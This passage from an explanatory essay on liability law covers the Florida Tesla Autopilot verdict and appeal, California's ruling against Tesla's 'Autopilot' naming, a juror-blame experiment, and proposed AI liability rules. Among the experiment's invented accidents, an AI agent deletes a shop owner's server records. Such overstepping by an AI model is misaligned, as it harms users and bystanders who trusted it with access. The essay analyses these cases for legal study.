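The plaintiffs proposed three main changes to Tesla's design: using location data to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, watching the driver with a camera, and making the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes these changes and argues against them. One of the plaintiffs' experts also thought a longer wait after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

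Tesla's manual warned drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a rural road with junctions. The parties disputed whether he had ever opened the manual, but a restriction in the software would have worked either way.

Tesla (2025) replied in its post-trial motion that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee had overridden the safety features by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The Chamber of Commerce adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may stop for threats that aren't there and be hit from behind. This is a serious objection to automatic braking but a much weaker one to a longer wait after a strikeout, which would have inconvenienced only drivers who kept ignoring the alerts. Still, nobody can be sure that a longer wait would have kept McGee from reaching for his phone,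 and the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have been distracted even without Autopilot.

The easiest way to prevent the crash depends on the period considered. In the last five seconds, McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid it, as the parties agreed. But over the previous three months, Tesla's system had repeatedly recorded his inattention without significantly restricting his use of Autopilot. On these facts, it is reasonable to find both at fault and to assign more of the fault to the driver.

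### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Tesla's share of the $129 million is about $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million and $23.1 million, which exclude McGee's share.

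McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Florida juries can still assign fault to someone who has settled, and the state has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla does not owe the other $86.4 million. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have sought that money from Tesla too, less a credit for McGee's settlement.

Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In most states, a driver as much at fault as McGee would collect nothing. Florida joined those states in 2023 by barring claims from people more than 50 per cent at fault, but the change does not affect this suit, which began in 2021. A company could therefore sell the same car with the same advertising and owe tens of millions of dollars if a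 bystander dies but nothing if the driver dies.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. To do so, it had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence, meaning a conscious disregard for people's safety. McGee's fault did not reduce this sum, which makes up 82 per cent of what Tesla owes. Hanson Bridgett compares the award with Tesla's market value of about $1 trillion, but misplaces the decimal point and gives a percentage a hundred times too low. The correct figure is 0.02 per cent, which is still small.

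The division of fault may nevertheless affect the punitive award, because Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla argues that a court must subtract the driver's share before tripling the compensatory damages, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million. If the court used the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the cap would be $387 million, higher than the punitive award. Tesla mainly argues that it should pay no punitive damages, because a Florida appeals court rejected them in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), on evidence Tesla considers materially identical.

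Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, and a coalition that included the Chamber of Commerce filed another. Both groups warn that large awards will discourage innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March, according to Electrek. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

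The jurors gave one figure, 33 per cent, for Tesla's whole contribution, so even if the verdict survives, we cannot tell from it how much was due to marketing. They also heard evidence about Tesla's handling of the crash data, and Tesla says this evidence prejudiced them. In October 2025, after the trial, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations because an independent researcher had recovered data that it had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla also objects that the plaintiffs presented Musk's predictions about future cars as if they described the 2019 model, and Bloom had criticised their lawyers for taking some of his statements out of context.

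### California's case against the names

In November 2023, while the Florida case was going on, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had also advertised that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

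Tesla's lawyers argued that numerous disclosures told drivers to supervise the features, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). They also argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates. Tesla also said in its defence that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, Electrek (2026) reported. After a five-day hearing, an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla and described the names as part of a "long but unlawful tradition" of deliberately using ambiguity to mislead consumers.

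The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

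By 17 February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and it avoided both suspensions, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had earlier changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla also asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the ruling, complaining that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026).

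The case changed the marketing but compensated no one. Buyers who want money back have to sue, and they again face the problem of proving that they saw the claims. In an appeal against a class action over its self-driving claims, Tesla argues that the evidence does not show that the buyers saw them, according to Law360's *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw ‘Self-Driving’ Claim* (2026). Investors who sued over statements about the technology have already lost. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit read Musk's statements as claiming only that a driver with the technology is safer than one without it.

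### A careless driver and unlawful marketing

A driver can be mostly at fault for a crash even if the car's marketing was unlawful. The Florida jury had to divide responsibility for one crash into shares that added up to 100 per cent. The DMV had to decide whether Tesla's names and descriptions would mislead consumers. That does not depend on how any one driver behaved, so McGee's search for his phone has no bearing on whether "Autopilot" is an accurate name. Likewise, Tesla's 33 per cent share of the responsibility for the crash does not measure how misleading its marketing was.

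The DMV's case also concerned later advertising, from May 2021 onwards, two years after the crash. Tesla had used the name "Autopilot" long before then, but the California ruling does not establish that whatever McGee saw in 2019 was unlawful.

McGee's beliefs help explain the division of fault. He knew he was responsible for driving, which supports his larger share. But he wrongly thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, which supports giving Tesla a share if the company encouraged that belief. Many drivers in Singer and Jenness's study also knew they had to watch the road but were wrong about what the system could detect.

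The same reasoning applies to a lawyer who files invented citations after buying a tool that the seller advertised as free of hallucinations. The lawyer has breached a duty to the court, and the seller may have broken consumer-protection law. A court that fines the lawyer does not reduce the fine because of the advertisement, since the fine punishes the lawyer's own conduct. The *Couvrette* judge divided the opponents' legal fees 85 to 15, but only between two lawyers.

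### When jurors blame the AI

Jurors may want to blame the AI itself, but it is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued or pay damages. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on who receives that blame instead. Each of 199 American adults judged two of four invented accidents with losses of $100,000. In one, a man with a kidney condition followed a friend's AI-generated diet and the friend's own advice to fast. In another, an AI agent deleted a shop owner's records from a server he shared with a neighbour. The third involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and the fourth involved an unpublished novel that leaked through an AI model.

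Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one accident. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the change in two ways. Three participants who judged the leaked novel show the difference. All three first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI.

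| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Blame moved, broader measure | Blame moved, stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | No | No |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | Yes | No |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | Yes | Yes |

The broader measure assumes that the company should take over the AI's entire share of the blame, as an employer answers for an employee. Blame counts as moved if the victim's or the user's share rises noticeably and the company takes on less than this. That happened in 71 of the 97 records (73 per cent) in which someone had blamed the AI, each record being one person's judgment of one accident. The stricter measure assumes that the AI's share should be divided among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares, as Participant B did, and counts only increases beyond that. These occurred in 26 of 95 records (27 per cent). The other two records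 were excluded because the AI had received all the fault, so there were no proportions to use.

These shifts can cost the victim money. If the company had taken over the AI's share, Participant C's victim would have recovered $90,000 under pure comparative fault. With the percentages C chose, the victim would recover $75,000.

The 73 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the company should always answer for the AI. The researchers wrote two of the accidents so that the company did not cause the harm, and they account for about a quarter of the 97 records. In those cases, moving blame away from the company may have been correct. The 27 per cent figure does not depend on this assumption, but the study had no comparison group that simply answered the same question twice. Some people would probably have changed their percentages anyway.

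The study also differed from a real jury trial. All participants had a bachelor's degree or higher and had completed at least 100 earlier studies on the recruitment site. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 didn't finish it. The rest read short descriptions, without hearing lawyers or witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. The results suggest that jurors may shift an AI's blame to the victim or user, but they don't show how often real juries would do so.

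The diet case suggests that ignoring a targeted warning can greatly reduce a victim's compensation. The AI had told anyone with a kidney condition to consult a doctor before following its plan, and the victim knew he had one. Participants assigned him 64 per cent of the fault, on average, even though his friend's advice to fast had caused the injury. In most states, that share would bar him from recovering any damages.

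The experiment did not vary what the company had promised, which is the question that matters most for capability claims. However, one participant increased the company's share of the fault for the leaked novel from 10 to 51 per cent, assuming that the company had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe. This may suggest that reassuring claims shift a lot of blame to the company, but the participant had just learned that a company with 51 per cent of the fault would owe the victim's full damages, and may have assumed this to justify that result.

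After learning how their percentages would affect the money, participants crossed a cliff in only 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned only rules without cliffs. One participant repeated the same reasons but reduced a victim's share of the fault from 50 to 49 per cent, which would have raised the victim's recovery from nothing to $51,000. Real juries may cross cliffs more often. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put victims above 50 per cent in states with a 51 per cent bar than in states with pure comparative fault. Other differences between the states could explain the result.

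### New rules for sharing AI liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This would help a client or bystander who couldn't collect from the user. It would not help if jurors shifted blame from the AI to the victim, or if the user was the only person harmed and had only one company to sue. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that joint and several liability could be a heavy burden on small AI companies, which might have to pay for a customer's mistakes as well as their own.

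Courts could also treat an AI system's errors as the company's own, as they already do with employees' errors. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The appeals court added the two shares, which put the employer above the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability. If a judge told jurors to count an AI's errors as the company's, they would have less blame to shift to the victim. The instruction would have to distinguish the AI's error from the user's failure to check it, or the company would pay for both.

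The European Union's new product liability directive makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. If the company that developed the patient's assistant and the company that marketed it were both liable, the patient could collect the full compensation from either. The companies would then have to divide the cost between themselves.

Colorado will divide liability by fault, but only for discrimination. In May 2026 it replaced its AI Act with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility. This rule applies to suits under the state's antidiscrimination law over consequential decisions, such as hiring, that an automated system materially influenced. Suppose a rejected job applicant loses $100,000 because a developer sold biased screening software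 and an employer ignored signs of the bias. If a court found the developer 70 per cent at fault and the employer 30, their shares would be $70,000 and $30,000.

This rule would not help the lawyer's client or the patient, because their claims do not involve discrimination. It also does not need to address whether the injured person wrongly relied on the software, since a job applicant usually never sees the output and cannot check it. Colorado's approach is therefore a better model for dividing responsibility between the marketer and the clinic than between the marketer and a user who could have checked the output.

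The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would apply more widely. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) explains that the bill would let people sue AI developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. The warranty claim could be especially useful to buyers of AI subscriptions, because courts disagree about whether the existing warranty rules for goods cover those subscriptions.

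The bill would also make deployers liable if they misused an AI system and harmed someone. It is unclear whether that would cover the clinic, which used the assistant much as the marketer intended. If not, the patient would still need an ordinary negligence claim to hold the clinic responsible for leaving drug questions unsupervised. Senators introduced the bill in September 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

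Stone compares the bill with *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a pending suit in New York over sexualised images that a chatbot made from photographs of the plaintiff. The plaintiff sued the company but not the unidentified users who had asked for the images. The case raises the same problem of collecting from people who are missing or can't pay, although these users misused the tool deliberately rather than relying on it mistakenly. Where several liability applies and jurors can assign fault to people outside the suit, a company can reduce what it owes by blaming its users, whom the victim may never find.
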